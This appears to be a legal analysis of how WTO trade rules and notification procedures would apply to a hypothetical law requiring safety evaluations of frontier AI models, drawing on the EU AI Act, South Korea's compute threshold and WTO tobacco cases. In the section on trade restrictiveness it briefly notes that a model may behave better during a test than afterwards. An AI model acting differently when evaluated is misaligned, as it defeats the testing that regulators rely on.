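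The invented law could therefore comply with GATS in one country but possibly breach it in another. A country with a full commitment has promised not to limit the number of service suppliers, and the Appellate Body held in *US – Gambling* (2005) that a complete ban on a service can amount to a quota of zero. Sekine sees a similar risk for the AI Act where it keeps a service off the EU market without a matching limit in the EU's schedule. Clause (d), the power to suspend a model, could raise the same problem. Whether a safety purpose excuses a breach is a separate question.

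Which service sector an AI product belongs to can also be uncertain. Governments wrote most schedules in the 1990s, long before companies sold chatbots that give medical advice, and the schedules cover on average only about a third of service subsectors. Many countries have promised to admit computer services, but far fewer have promised to admit health services. A developer would therefore argue that a chatbot's medical advice is a computer service, while a cautious health ministry would argue that it is a health service.

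In an earlier doctoral thesis, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Soprana (2022) identifies a similar uncertainty about how AI services cross borders, because GATS commitments vary with how a company supplies its service. A developer that answers users in Kenya from California supplies the service across the border. If it opens a data centre and a subsidiary in Nairobi, part of the service may count as coming from a local establishment, for which Kenya may have made different commitments.

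### How little GATS requires governments to announce

The GATS transparency article mostly concerns laws that a government has already adopted, whereas under the TBT Agreement other governments receive the draft while the drafting government can still change it. Under GATS, a member must publish relevant measures promptly, normally by the time they take effect. At least once a year, it must also tell the WTO's Council for Trade in Services about new laws that significantly affect trade in the sectors it has committed. A government with no commitment on computer services does not have to report an AI law that affects only those services.

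According to the WTO, 72 governments, which account for 92.5 per cent of world services trade, have committed to further disciplines on domestic regulation that entered into force in February 2024. These call for governments to publish draft rules on licensing, qualifications and technical standards in advance, let interested people comment and consider the comments. For a rule like clause (a), this brings the services rules considerably closer to the TBT system, but governments still do not have to send their drafts to other governments. The disciplines also apply only to sectors in which the country has made commitments.

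### Why governments notify AI laws anyway

In 2021 the EU notified its draft AI Act under the TBT Agreement, which applies to products, although the Act also covers standalone software. This seems inconsistent with the EU's view that digital deliveries are services. But even if standalone software is a service, the Act is partly a product law because it covers AI inside physical products, and notifying only the provisions on those products would be impractical.

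A government also loses very little by notifying more laws than it has to. Da Fonseca Azevedo observes that nobody will criticise a member for being too transparent. If a government fails to notify a law the agreement covers, it breaches the agreement and loses the chance to hear objections early.

The notification form lets governments avoid classifying AI as a good or a service. Members can identify the products a measure covers with a code from any of several lists. The EU chose the information technology code from an international classification of standards, which is not specific to goods. Kenya used the customs code for electrical machinery when it notified a code of practice on AI applications. Neither code settles whether AI is a good or a service. Da Fonseca Azevedo argues that the EU's notification does not prove that the AI Act is a technical regulation, and that lawyers should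 still test the Act against the case law.

The table places each clause of the invented law under the agreement that most likely covers it. This assumes that clause (a) comes with a stated limit that a model must meet. Every clause falls under at least one agreement, because GATS covers almost any rule on a company that sells AI services across borders.

| Clause | TBT Agreement | GATS | Most likely placing |
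|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluation before release | Covers models inside physical products, as a technical regulation with a conformity assessment procedure; doubtful for downloadable weights | Covers models offered online | Both |
| (b) Safety framework and incident reports | Probably does not cover them, as they are duties on the company | Covers them | GATS |
| (c) Inspection of code and weights | Covers inspections that check a physical product against a requirement | Covers inspections of online providers | Both, but mainly GATS |
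| (d) Suspension of a model | Covers the power where it enforces a requirement for a physical product; probably not an order against one named model | Covers it, and may conflict with a market access commitment | Both, but mainly GATS |

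## How does WTO notification work, and what has it done to AI laws?

WTO notification lets other governments comment on a draft law but not block it. A country outside the EU that notified the invented law would normally allow 60 days for comments, then leave six months between publishing the law and bringing it into force. If it did neither, the law would still bind developers. They would have to persuade another government to complain, and even a successful complaint would not cancel the law.

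The EU's AI Act is the best-known AI law to have gone through WTO notification. China objected to it in at least five meetings of the TBT Committee, where WTO members discuss each other's technical rules. The final Act moved towards China's position on two of China's four main objections, but other influences better explain those changes.

The TBT Agreement covers only products, so it is certain to apply to the invented law only where a model is part of a product such as a robot or a car. The dates below assume that the government notifies the whole law as a precaution.

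### Which drafts a government must notify

Under Article 2.9 of the agreement, a government must notify a draft technical regulation (in the WTO sense) if the draft may significantly affect other members' trade and either no relevant international standard exists or the draft does not follow it. Article 5.6 sets matching conditions for conformity assessment procedures.

The TBT Committee has advised governments to judge the effect on trade by the value of imports, their likely growth and how hard it would be for foreign producers to comply. A rule that makes importing easier can also count as affecting trade. Clause (a) of the invented law, which requires an evaluation of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, would easily meet this condition in most countries, because almost every model above the threshold comes from abroad.

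The condition about standards could exempt some AI rules. According to da Fonseca Azevedo, the joint AI subcommittee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was working on 36 more. A year later it had published 37 in total. A country that required AI companies to follow one of these standards, and added nothing to it, might not have to notify. But clause (a) needs a pass mark for dangerous capabilities, and no agreed international standard sets one.

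If both conditions are met, Article 2.9 requires the government to do four things:

- publish a notice early enough for foreign companies to learn of the plan
- notify other members, through the WTO Secretariat, of the products covered and the reasons for the rule
- send copies of the draft to members that ask for it
- allow reasonable time for written comments, discuss them on request and take them into account

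A member can take comments into account without accepting them. Other members can ask for a discussion but cannot lengthen the wait the way a detailed opinion does in the EU.

The notification is a short form with the draft's title and purpose, the deadline for comments and a contact address. The WTO publishes it on a website called ePing, so a developer can find out about a foreign draft without help from its own government. But comments under the agreement pass between governments, so a developer in California would normally ask American trade officials to send its objections. Some countries also consult companies directly.

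### Time to comment and time to adapt

The agreement does not define a reasonable time for comments. The Committee recommends that governments allow at least 60 days and encourages those that can to allow 90. In January 2026 Japan gave other members 60 days to comment on a draft rule for wireless equipment, while the United States gave 44 days on one of its drafts. Vietnam allowed 30 days in June 2026 for a rule on liquefied gas stations. A government that allowed only 30 days for an AI law would fall short of the recommendation, but a complaining member would still have to show that 30 days was unreasonable.

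After adoption, Articles 2.12 and 5.9 require a reasonable interval between publishing a rule and bringing it into force, so that foreign producers, especially those in developing countries, can adapt. Ministers agreed in Doha in 2001 that this normally means at least six months, unless waiting that long would defeat the rule's purpose.

This order differs from the EU's, where the wait comes before adoption and the law can take effect as soon as the government adopts it. A parliament outside the EU can vote without waiting for a standstill, but the regulator may then have to wait six months before enforcing the law.

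### The American ban on clove cigarettes

The leading case on the interval is *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012). In June 2009 the United States adopted a law that banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove, fruit and chocolate, but not menthol. The ban took effect three months later. Indonesia, which made most of the clove cigarettes sold in the United States, challenged the law at the WTO. It won because the law discriminated by exempting menthol and because three months was too short an interval.

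The Appellate Body had to decide what weight to give the Doha decision, which is not part of the TBT Agreement. It held that the decision was a later agreement among the members on how to read the words "reasonable interval". A complaining country therefore only has to show that the interval was shorter than six months. The other side must then justify it by showing one of the following:

- the rule answered an urgent problem
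- the complaining country's producers could adapt in less time
- a wait of six months would have made the rule ineffective

The United States showed none of these, so three months was too short. The panel that first heard the dispute had also found that the United States failed to notify the draft as required.

Neither procedural finding ended the ban on clove cigarettes. By the appeal ruling in April 2012, the ban had been in force for two and a half years, and Indonesian producers had long since had their six months. The two governments settled the dispute in October 2014, and the ban stayed. The case is still a useful warning, but a country that rushes a rule risks an adverse ruling years later rather than losing the rule.

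A government might more easily justify a shorter interval for an AI law. A cigarette factory has to change its ingredients, packaging and stock, while a developer that already tests its models might arrange an approved evaluation in two or three months. Large developers also release new models several times a year, so a six-month wait could let one or two go out without the required evaluation. The government could reasonably argue that this defeats the law's purpose. That argument would be weaker if there were no approved testers yet, because developers could not comply however quickly they worked.

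### Urgent rules

Article 2.10 lets a government skip the notice, the early notification and the comment period if it faces an urgent threat to national security, the environment, or people's health or safety, even one that has not yet caused harm. Article 5.7 allows the same for conformity assessment procedures. The six-month interval does not apply in these cases either. The government must notify the rule immediately when it adopts it, explain the urgent problem and accept comments afterwards.

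These conditions are looser than the EU's, which require serious and unforeseeable circumstances. Under the WTO rule, a threat is enough, national security is a listed ground, and no organisation has to approve the request before the law takes effect. If researchers found that a widely available model could disable hospital systems, a government could adopt clause (d), the power to suspend a model, and use it the same day.

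A government would find it harder to describe the whole hypothetical law as urgent. Safety frameworks and incident reports are permanent arrangements, and a parliament that had debated them for two years would struggle to explain why it could not wait 60 days for comments. The government could solve this by splitting the law, adopting the suspension power at once and notifying the other clauses in the ordinary way.

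### A calendar for the invented law

Suppose a country outside the EU notifies the draft on 1 February 2027, the date used earlier for the EU calendar. It gives other members 60 days to comment and takes another month to consider the comments.

| Step | Date | How firm the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| The government notifies the draft | 1 February 2027 | Binding if the TBT Agreement covers the law |
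| The comment period ends | 2 April 2027 | The agreement requires reasonable time; 60 days is a recommendation |
| Parliament adopts the law and the government publishes it | 3 May 2027 | The agreement sets no minimum wait after comments close |
| The law enters into force | 3 November 2027 | Normally at least six months after publication |

The process takes nine months, compared with about three for an EU member state that faces no objection. But the government can avoid most of the delay by planning ahead. If it notifies the bill while parliament is debating it, the comment period adds no time. The six months can also run while the regulator hires staff and approves testers, which it would have to do anyway.

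An EU member state may have to follow both the EU and WTO timetables. Ireland notified its draft rules on alcohol labels to the WTO, and in June 2023 the United States, Mexico and the Dominican Republic raised them in the Committee, supported by nine other governments. An Irish rule on robots that contain AI models could likewise need one notification to the European Commission and another to the WTO.

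These WTO articles don't stop a government from adopting a draft or make an adopted law void. Courts rarely help companies either. American law lets only the federal government rely on the WTO agreements in court, and the EU's courts generally do not let a company use WTO law to challenge an EU act. A developer could escape a fine in an EU member state if the government failed to notify the law through TRIS, but elsewhere it would usually have to pay the same fine even if the government had failed to notify the WTO.

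### Rules made by states and provinces

The duty to notify also covers the technical regulations of American states and Canadian provinces (Article 3.2) and their conformity assessment procedures (Article 7.2), but not those of cities. The central government sends the notification and is responsible to other members if a state or province breaks the rules. The standard form has a line for naming any local government involved, as in a notification for a Chinese medical device that the WTO (2025) circulated in November 2025.

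State rules do reach the Committee. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023), a list for the June 2023 meeting, includes a Washington State rule on chemicals in consumer products. The United States had notified the rule, and South Korea, China and Japan objected to it. In August 2025 the United States notified a Californian proposal on nail products. In June 2024 the United States itself objected, with the EU's support, to Quebec's law on the French language.

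If an American state required tests of chatbots in toys, the federal government would therefore have a rule to notify. California's frontier AI law is less likely to qualify for notification because it mainly requires companies to publish and report information, so it would probably fall under the WTO's rules on services. Massachusetts's proposed evaluation requirement is closer to a product rule, but most models it covered would be online services.

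Under the 1994 act that brought the WTO agreements into American law, a court can strike down a state law for breaching them only if the federal government sues. Foreign developers cannot bring that case. The federal government could in theory use this power against a state AI law it disliked, but it is unlikely to, because it would have to argue in public that an American state's law broke an international agreement.

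### How a trade concern works

A government that is unhappy with another member's rule, or with its answers about the rule, can raise a specific trade concern in the TBT Committee. The rule may be a draft or already in force, and the member cannot avoid criticism by not notifying it. For example, the United States, the EU and others have repeatedly raised China's Cybersecurity Law, although the WTO's lists show no notification for it.

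The WTO's *16-18 November 2022 TBT Committee Meeting Annotated Draft Agenda* (2022) gives the timetable for one meeting. Members could enter concerns until 27 October, 20 days before the meeting, and the Secretariat circulated the list on 1 November. Members raising concerns were to upload their statements by 11 November, and the governments they criticised had until the day before the meeting to upload replies. At the meeting, the members raising a concern spoke first, followed by any supporters. The minutes were due at the end of January.

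This timetable does not work very well for a law that passes quickly. If the Committee met on 9 March 2027, members would have to submit a concern about the invented law by 17 February, 16 days after its notification. Most would probably wait for the summer meeting, after parliament had adopted the law on 3 May. They could still send written comments by 2 April, which would be more likely to influence the text.

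The Committee cannot order a government to change anything, and a concern can stay on its agenda for years. By March 2024, members had already raised an Indian rule on tyres 44 times, which amounts to nearly 15 years of discussion at three regular meetings a year.

### China's concern about the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU notified it to WTO members on 11 November 2021 as document G/TBT/N/EU/850. The notification listed the draft's objectives as consumer protection, human health and safety, the prevention of deceptive practices, quality requirements and harmonisation. It described the draft as limited to the minimum requirements needed to deal with the risks of AI.

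China raised specific trade concern 736 in March 2022. It first objected to the definition of AI and to regulators' access to source code, then added objections to conformity assessment and penalties in November 2022 and during 2023. These objections can be compared with the Act's final text.

| Subject | China's objection | The EU's reply | The final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Too broad; the EU should narrow it | The definition was as technology-neutral as possible and drew on that of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | Narrower: it drops the draft's list of techniques, which included ordinary statistical methods |
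| Source code | The EU should remove the regulators' right of access | Regulators must give reasons, and need access to check high-risk systems | Keeps access, but only when documents and tests have proved insufficient |
| Conformity assessment | Concern about the procedures | Providers follow the assessment that the relevant laws prescribe | Keeps the same general approach |
| Penalties | Disproportionate | The model was existing law, such as the EU's data protection regulation | The highest fine rises from 6 to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover; fines for most other breaches fall from 4 to 3 per cent |

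The definition and the source code rule moved in the direction China wanted. But European governments and companies were also saying that the definition was broad, and the final wording closely follows the OECD's definition, which China did not write. The EU had already cited the OECD in its reply, so China's intervention may at most have added a little pressure to a change that was coming anyway.

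The evidence about source code is better. The news report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* describes internal Commission documents that Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained through a freedom of information request. In them, the Commission's trade department makes requests to its digital department about the draft. The report attributes the limits on source code access to a digital trade agreement. China's concern may have drawn attention to the issue, but the EU was already worried about one of its own treaties.

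No other government joined China. The WTO's agenda for November 2022 and its list for June 2023 both name only China. The June 2023 meeting was at least the fifth time China had raised the matter. At that meeting, ten governments raised an EU draft on pesticide residues, and seven more supported them. By March 2024, when the European Parliament approved the Act, concern 736 was not among the 70 concerns in the WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2024).

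Other governments had views on the Act, but they had better ways to express them than through the WTO. In October 2022 the United States sent its comments directly to the EU. Its *U.S. Non-Paper* (2022) praises the EU's approach and links many of its comments to growing cooperation through the EU–US Trade and Technology Council. It discusses the latest revision, then only a month old, whereas the WTO notification dated from the previous year. A government with that kind of access gains little from making the same points in front of more than 160 WTO members.

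The draft also changed a great deal after the notification. Early notification gives members more influence on a draft but less knowledge of the final law. The 2021 text had no rules on general-purpose models, the kind that clause (a) would cover, and nothing about systemic risk or the evaluation of the most powerful models. EU legislators added those rules later. The Committee's practice allows a government to circulate a revised notification when it substantially rewrites a draft, but the WTO has no equivalent of the EU rule that makes an unnotified amendment unenforceable.

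The concern did not delay the Act, which the EU adopted more than two and a half years after notifying it. The EU then gave developers more than six months to comply. Smuha writes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most provisions due to apply two years later. The first bans applied from February 2025, almost seven months after publication. The Act entered into force less than three weeks after publication, but a complaint about that would be hard to win, since companies had nothing to adapt to until the bans applied.

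### Other AI rules at the WTO

WTO members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products by June 2025 and raised about 50 concerns about such measures. These estimates come from a keyword search of the WTO's database and manual sorting. They cover 5G equipment, drones, connected devices, driverless cars and medical software as well as AI, so they are not a count of AI laws.

About one notified digital measure in ten has therefore led to a concern. The rate for all products is much lower. By November 2024 members had submitted 56,314 notifications and raised 846 concerns, or one for every 67 notifications. The notification count includes updates to earlier notifications, which exaggerates the difference, but digital rules still seem to attract objections at a higher rate. Members now submit roughly 4,000 notifications a year, including updates.

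The only AI measures known to have been notified to the WTO are the EU's AI Act and Kenya's code of practice on AI applications. No notification is known for South Korea's AI Basic Act, Vietnam's AI law or the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It is also unclear whether China has notified its rules on generative AI, because technical standards for such rules may appear under other titles. The absence of a notification would not prove a breach, since much of this legislation regulates online services or the conduct of companies.

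AI inside machines has produced more ordinary disputes. In November 2022 China raised concerns about a notified EU rule on approving fully automated vehicles. The WTO listed the rule as a proposal, although the Commission had adopted it that August. In June 2023 China raised concerns about the EU's draft cybersecurity rules for connected products. A safety law for driverless cars or household robots would probably meet similar objections, and the TBT Agreement would almost certainly cover it.

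The closest known case from 2026 concerns cybersecurity. *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese representatives told the WTO in May that both EU bills could break its rules. The cybersecurity bill would let the EU designate certain countries as security risks, which would affect Chinese suppliers much more directly than the AI Act did. There is no known concern from 2025 or 2026 about a law requiring safety tests of AI models.

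### What the Committee's discussions achieve

Supporters of the Committee see it as a place where governments can review each other's AI laws before they are final. Most other international work on AI offers nothing similar. Da Fonseca Azevedo points out that many AI instruments are voluntary principles or have few participants. The Council of Europe's binding AI convention had ten signatories when she wrote in 2024. WTO rules bind a far larger membership and come with a system for settling disputes.

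The WTO has had no working appeal tribunal since the end of 2019, which may have made its committees more useful. Members have raised more trade concerns across the WTO since then, which suggests that governments are discussing problems over which they might once have threatened a case. China received public answers to its questions about the AI Act without starting a dispute. Its companies learned, for instance, that European regulators would have to give reasons before demanding source code.

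But the minutes contain little detailed examination of AI rules. Members ask sensible questions but seldom propose technical solutions, and the government that wrote the draft usually explains why it is already reasonable. The two governments continue to discuss many concerns in private meetings, and the public record does not show what they agreed. The EU's published replies to China defended its draft on every point.

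Lack of time is part of the reason. According to the WTO's *Members spotlight transparency and development in discussions on standards and regulations* (2025), members raised 78 concerns in one week of June 2025, 20 of them new. If the Committee spent three six-hour days on nothing else, it would have less than 14 minutes per concern to hear the critics, their supporters and the reply. By 2021, delegates were reading out their governments' positions at such length that the Committee needed extra sessions, and the Secretariat proposed a meeting on how to speed things up.

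Smaller governments also struggle with the number of drafts. In November 2022 India complained that Brazil had issued 67 notifications on chemical and pharmaceutical products in six months without leaving enough time to respond. A trade ministry with a few officials is unlikely to have anyone who can judge whether 10^26 operations is a sensible threshold. Even a large ministry may have to ask its country's AI companies, which have an interest in the answer.

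The Committee is better suited to practical questions from other governments, such as whether clause (a) accepts an evaluation done abroad, whether a foreign tester can apply for approval, or how long approval takes. An official can answer these in a few minutes, and the answers may reveal a trade barrier that the drafters did not intend. A short exchange of prepared statements will not settle whether the test measures the right dangers, which is a question for specialists.

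Members could improve the procedure without amending the agreement. In 2014, the WTO's committee on food safety and animal and plant health adopted a procedure that lets two governments discuss a concern with a facilitator, on a timetable, and report the result. The same approach would let a small group of governments bring their model evaluators to a discussion of clause (a). The WTO reported in October 2025 that members were considering changes to the notification process and to how ePing tracks measures. Better tracking would help with laws like the AI Act, which change substantially after notification. Governments already report the final stages on a simple form, such as the WTO's *Energy Conservation Program* (2025), an American update on a test procedure for air conditioners. The form has boxes for publication and entry into force, but none for the comments the government accepted.

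## Could a WTO panel find a model evaluation law unlawful?

A WTO panel could find parts of the invented law unlawful, though probably not the basic requirement to test powerful models before release. Clause (a) requires a model trained with at least 10^26 operations to pass an evaluation by an approved tester. Its weakest point is that it gives no credit for an equivalent evaluation done abroad. Clause (d), which lets the regulator suspend a model, would be hard to challenge until the regulator used it unfairly. A government that lost might still keep its law unchanged for years, because the WTO's appeal system has broken down.

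No WTO dispute is known to have concerned an AI safety rule. Governments had brought 644 disputes by March 2026, according to the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taiwan. The newest ones it lists are about steel, tariffs, India's car and renewable energy industries, and the EU's carbon charge on imports. The nearest case to AI is probably DS615, listed by the US Trade Representative's office, in which China complained about US export controls on semiconductors, including chips used to train AI models. Clause (a), by contrast, concerns what a country lets foreign companies sell in its own market.

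### The complaint

Suppose a country outside the EU has adopted the invented law. A foreign company wants to sell a household robot there, and the model inside it took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. A local company wants to sell a rival robot whose model took 8 × 10^25. The foreign company has to pay for an evaluation and wait for the result, while the local company can sell its robot at once. The TBT Agreement applies because the models are inside machines.

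The foreign company's government would claim that the law discriminates against the company's robots (Article 2.1) and restricts trade more than necessary (Article 2.2). It would probably also make a much weaker claim, that the law ignores international standards (Article 2.4). Each claim needs its own proof, so a panel can reject one and uphold another. In *US – Clove Cigarettes*, the panel rejected Indonesia's claim that the American ban on clove cigarettes restricted trade more than necessary, but upheld its discrimination claim.

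### When an unequal effect is discrimination

A government that alleges discrimination must first show that the imported and domestic products are "like" each other. The Appellate Body treats this mainly as a question of whether they compete. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* (2012), the panel in the clove cigarettes case wanted the ban's health purpose to shape the comparison. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that a health risk counts at this stage only if it affects how the products compete, for example because buyers avoid the riskier one. Two robots that the same customers choose between are therefore like products, even if the government thinks one of them contains a more dangerous model.

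The complaining government must then show that the rule makes it harder for its products to compete. A rule can do this without mentioning where products come from. The American ban did not mention origin, but it covered clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, and exempted menthol cigarettes, which American companies mostly made.

A €2 million evaluation is a heavier burden for a foreign developer with few local customers than for a local market leader, but that does not by itself establish discrimination. In an earlier case about cigarettes in the Dominican Republic, Honduras complained that a bond required of every seller cost an importer more per cigarette than it cost two domestic producers. The Appellate Body rejected the argument because the difference came from the importer's lower sales. The foreign robot maker has a better argument about the threshold, which determines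 who has to pay. If four of the seven foreign robots on the market contain models above the threshold of 10^26 operations and none of the three local ones does, the rule clearly burdens the foreign group more.

The WTO Appellate Body held in *US – Clove Cigarettes* that a rule may harm imports if the harm "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction". The government must have a proper reason for the distinction and apply that reason even-handedly. A panel looks at how the rule is designed and how it works in practice.

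The United States failed this part of the test. Its stated aim was to reduce smoking by young people, who like flavoured cigarettes because the flavour hides the harshness of the smoke, but menthol hides it too. The United States argued that banning menthol would create a black market and send millions of addicted smokers to their doctors. The Appellate Body doubted this because ordinary cigarettes would still be on sale. *The Cloves AB Report* (2012), a trade lawyers' commentary on the IELP Blog, attributes the result mainly to the judges' scepticism about treating clove and menthol differently.

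*US – Tuna II* concerned a mismatch between a rule and the risk it addressed. The United States set strict conditions for putting a "dolphin-safe" label on tuna from the eastern tropical Pacific, where Mexico's fleet chased and encircled dolphins to catch the tuna swimming beneath them. It required much less evidence for tuna from other oceans, although other fishing methods also killed dolphins there. In 2012 the Appellate Body found that the United States had not matched its conditions to the risks in each area. The United States responded by tightening its conditions for other fisheries rather than relaxing them for Mexico, and after two rounds of changes it won in 2018.

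A government can therefore end discrimination by making its law stricter for everyone else. If the local robot at 8 × 10^25 operations turned out to be as dangerous as the foreign one, the country could lower its threshold and test both. The foreign company would still have to pay for the evaluation, even after a successful challenge.

### South Korea's 10^26 threshold

The only known public argument of this kind about an AI law concerns South Korea. In 2025 its science ministry published a draft decree under the AI Basic Act that set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Operators of AI systems above it would have to send the ministry their risk management plans. The CCIA, an American technology trade association, objected that the threshold would mainly affect American developers and could conflict with South Korea's WTO commitments and its trade agreement with the United States.

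The association's best example was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered comparable in capability to models the decree would cover. DeepSeek trained it on about 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with about 37 billion parameters active for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the Korean threshold.

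The example fits Article 2.1, which also forbids treating one country's products worse than like products from another country. The United States could compare American models with Chinese ones without having to show that South Korea was protecting its own developers. As Indonesia did with clove and menthol cigarettes, it could argue that the product that escapes the rule has the same feature that is supposed to justify the rule.

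South Korea could reasonably reply that its case differs from the cigarettes case, where menthol had the very feature the ban targeted and everyone knew this when Congress passed the law. Nobody can know exactly what a model can do before testing it, so a regulator needs some way of deciding which models to look at. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a paper on a possible treaty, describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for this purpose. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concedes that they are imprecise but defends them as simple. A developer can estimate its computing use before training starts and so work out whether the law will apply. The ministry also had American practice in mind when it chose 10^26, which had appeared in a US executive order in 2023, so it is awkward to call the number anti-American.

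The defence weakens as small models improve. If 20 models on the market can help with a dangerous laboratory task and the threshold catches only five of them, it misses most of the models it is meant to find. The EU's AI Act deals with this better. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model that is just as capable, and a provider can argue that its own model does not belong in the category. Both provisions would help to show a panel that the aim is to find dangerous models.

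South Korea largely kept its draft decree. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement. According to the International Trade Administration, the final decree combines the computing threshold with other criteria, such as the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. These criteria reduce the number of American models covered, but DeepSeek-V3 would still fall outside the decree because of its low computing use.

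For now there may be little to complain about. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria when the law took effect, and that fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,300) and apply only to companies that ignore a corrective order. The CCIA conceded that the duties were not onerous and matched what companies already did voluntarily. A government can bring a WTO complaint without proving lost sales, but few would start a dispute over a duty that burdens nobody yet. A complaint will become more realistic as newer models pass the threshold.

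South Korea also requires some foreign companies, but no domestic ones, to appoint a local representative. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a report by the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that this duty should depend on a system's risk, not on the company's revenue or number of users. The Appellate Body has held that a formal difference in treatment is discriminatory only if it worsens the conditions of competition for foreign companies. A Korean company already has an office where the regulator can deliver an order, so asking a foreign one for an equivalent contact seems defensible.

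### Whether the evaluation is more restrictive than necessary

Under Article 2.2, a panel weighs how much the rule contributes to its objective, how much it restricts trade, and what would happen if the objective were not met. It then usually compares the rule with alternatives that the complaining government proposes. An alternative counts against the rule only if it restricts trade less, contributes as much to the objective and is reasonably available. Because the complaining government must prove its case, a panel that cannot decide should find for the country that made the rule.

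*Australia – Plain Packaging* is the best example of how a WTO panel reviews a disputed safety measure. Australia had required companies to sell tobacco in drab brown packs without logos, with the brand name in a standard typeface. Cuba, Honduras, the Dominican Republic and Indonesia complained. They argued that the packs did not reduce smoking and that Australia could instead have set a minimum buying age of 21, raised taxes, run better public campaigns, or vetted each pack design.

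In 2018 the panel found for Australia. Although the two sides' experts disagreed about smoking statistics, the panel accepted, on the evidence as a whole, that plain packaging helped reduce tobacco use alongside Australia's other measures. It also accepted that plain packaging restricted trade, since people who smoke less buy fewer imported cigarettes. But the complaining governments had not shown that any alternative would do as much for public health with less harm to trade. Two of the four panel reports were adopted and two were appealed, according to *WTO Panel Reports*, a list on WorldTradeLaw.net. The Appellate Body heard the appeals before it stopped working, and upheld the result in 2020.

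A government defending clause (a) could use the same approach. Evaluations miss some dangers, and a model may behave better during a test than afterwards. But the government would only have to show that testing contributes to safety alongside incident reports and the power to suspend a model. The complaining government could suggest several alternatives.

| Alternative to clause (a) | Does it restrict trade less? | Does it protect as well? |
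|---|---|---|
| Accept an equivalent evaluation from abroad | Yes, because the developer pays once and waits once | Yes, if the foreign tester is competent and its tests cover the same dangers |
| Let developers test their own models and have the regulator check the results | Yes, because it removes the wait for an approved tester | Doubtful, because a developer has an interest in passing |
| Test models after release | Yes, because nothing delays the launch | Possibly for an online model; not for weights that people have already downloaded |
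| Replace the computing threshold with a measure of capability | Perhaps not, because many more developers would have to test their models to learn whether the law applied | Probably better |

ITIF proposes something close to the third alternative. It wants South Korea to drop the threshold and have its AI safety institute test deployed models, arguing that training compute does not reliably predict risk. This would be sensible for many chatbots, because a provider can withdraw or change an online service within hours. It would be a poor substitute for clause (a) if a developer intends to publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. Whether it would suit robots depends on how quickly the maker can update or disable machines in people's homes.

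Accepting foreign evaluations is the alternative most likely to succeed, because it gives the regulator the same information for less money. Article 6.1 of the TBT Agreement also separately requires governments, whenever possible, to accept the results of other members' conformity assessment procedures if they are satisfied that these offer equivalent assurance. The adopting country could require foreign testers to be competent and independent of the developer, and to hand over their full results. But a rule that rejected every foreign evaluation, however good, would be hard to defend. Adding one sentence to clause (a) would remove most of this risk.

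The choice of approved testers could also lead to a complaint. Article 5 requires governments to give foreign suppliers access to conformity assessment on terms no less favourable than domestic suppliers get, and to avoid procedures stricter than needed for adequate confidence in the result. If the country had two approved testers and both served local robot makers first, a foreign company could complain about the queue without challenging the evaluation itself.

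### A catastrophe that has not happened

Tobacco had killed millions of people before Australia required plain packaging. The worst dangers that clause (a) addresses, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, have no comparable record of harm. A complaining government would argue that the adopting country was restricting trade because of an imagined risk.

Existing cases weaken this argument. In *EC – Asbestos*, the Appellate Body held that a government need not quantify a health risk and may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. In a 2007 case about Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, it accepted that a measure's benefits may take years to appear and that a government can support its case with sound qualitative reasoning. Both rulings were about the general exceptions in the WTO's agreement on goods, but a panel would probably reason similarly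 under Article 2.2. Under that article, governments must consider the available scientific and technical information. Unlike the WTO's agreement on food safety, it does not require a formal risk assessment for each measure.

WTO members may choose how much protection they want, so a panel would compare clause (a) with other ways of achieving that protection instead of deciding whether it was worth the money. Its value for money depends on how likely a disaster is, which nobody knows. If one evaluated model in 1,000 would otherwise cause €100 billion of damage, and an evaluation prevents half of such disasters, each evaluation is worth €50 million on average, far more than its €2 million cost. If the chance is one in a million, the same evaluation is worth only €50,000.

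The gravity of the possible harm also counts in the government's favour, since Article 2.2 requires panels to take account of the risks of failing to meet the objective. How much weight these risks should carry is less clear. *Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*, criticises this part of the test in particular. A panel could easily consider only how bad the worst outcome would be and ignore how likely it is, in which case almost any restriction on AI would seem necessary.

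The adopting country would therefore need evidence that links the danger to the models it tests. The most persuasive evidence might come from developers, because several of them publish safety frameworks in which they name dangerous capabilities and promise to test for them. A complaining government would find it difficult to argue that a risk is imaginary if its own companies already spend money measuring it. The adopting country's case would be weaker if it tested for something vague, such as "harm to society", or if its testers could fail a model without explaining why.

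### Why no standard decides the case

Article 2.4 requires governments to base technical regulations (in the WTO sense) on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's objective. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation goes further by conforming to such a standard, and pursues one of the objectives named in the agreement, a panel presumes that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although the complaining government can try to prove otherwise.

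In *EC – Sardines*, the EU lost because it had not based its rule on an international food standard. The standard allowed companies to sell several species as sardines if the label identified the species, while the EU allowed only one. Peru, whose fish the EU rule excluded, persuaded the judges that the standard would have protected European shoppers well enough.

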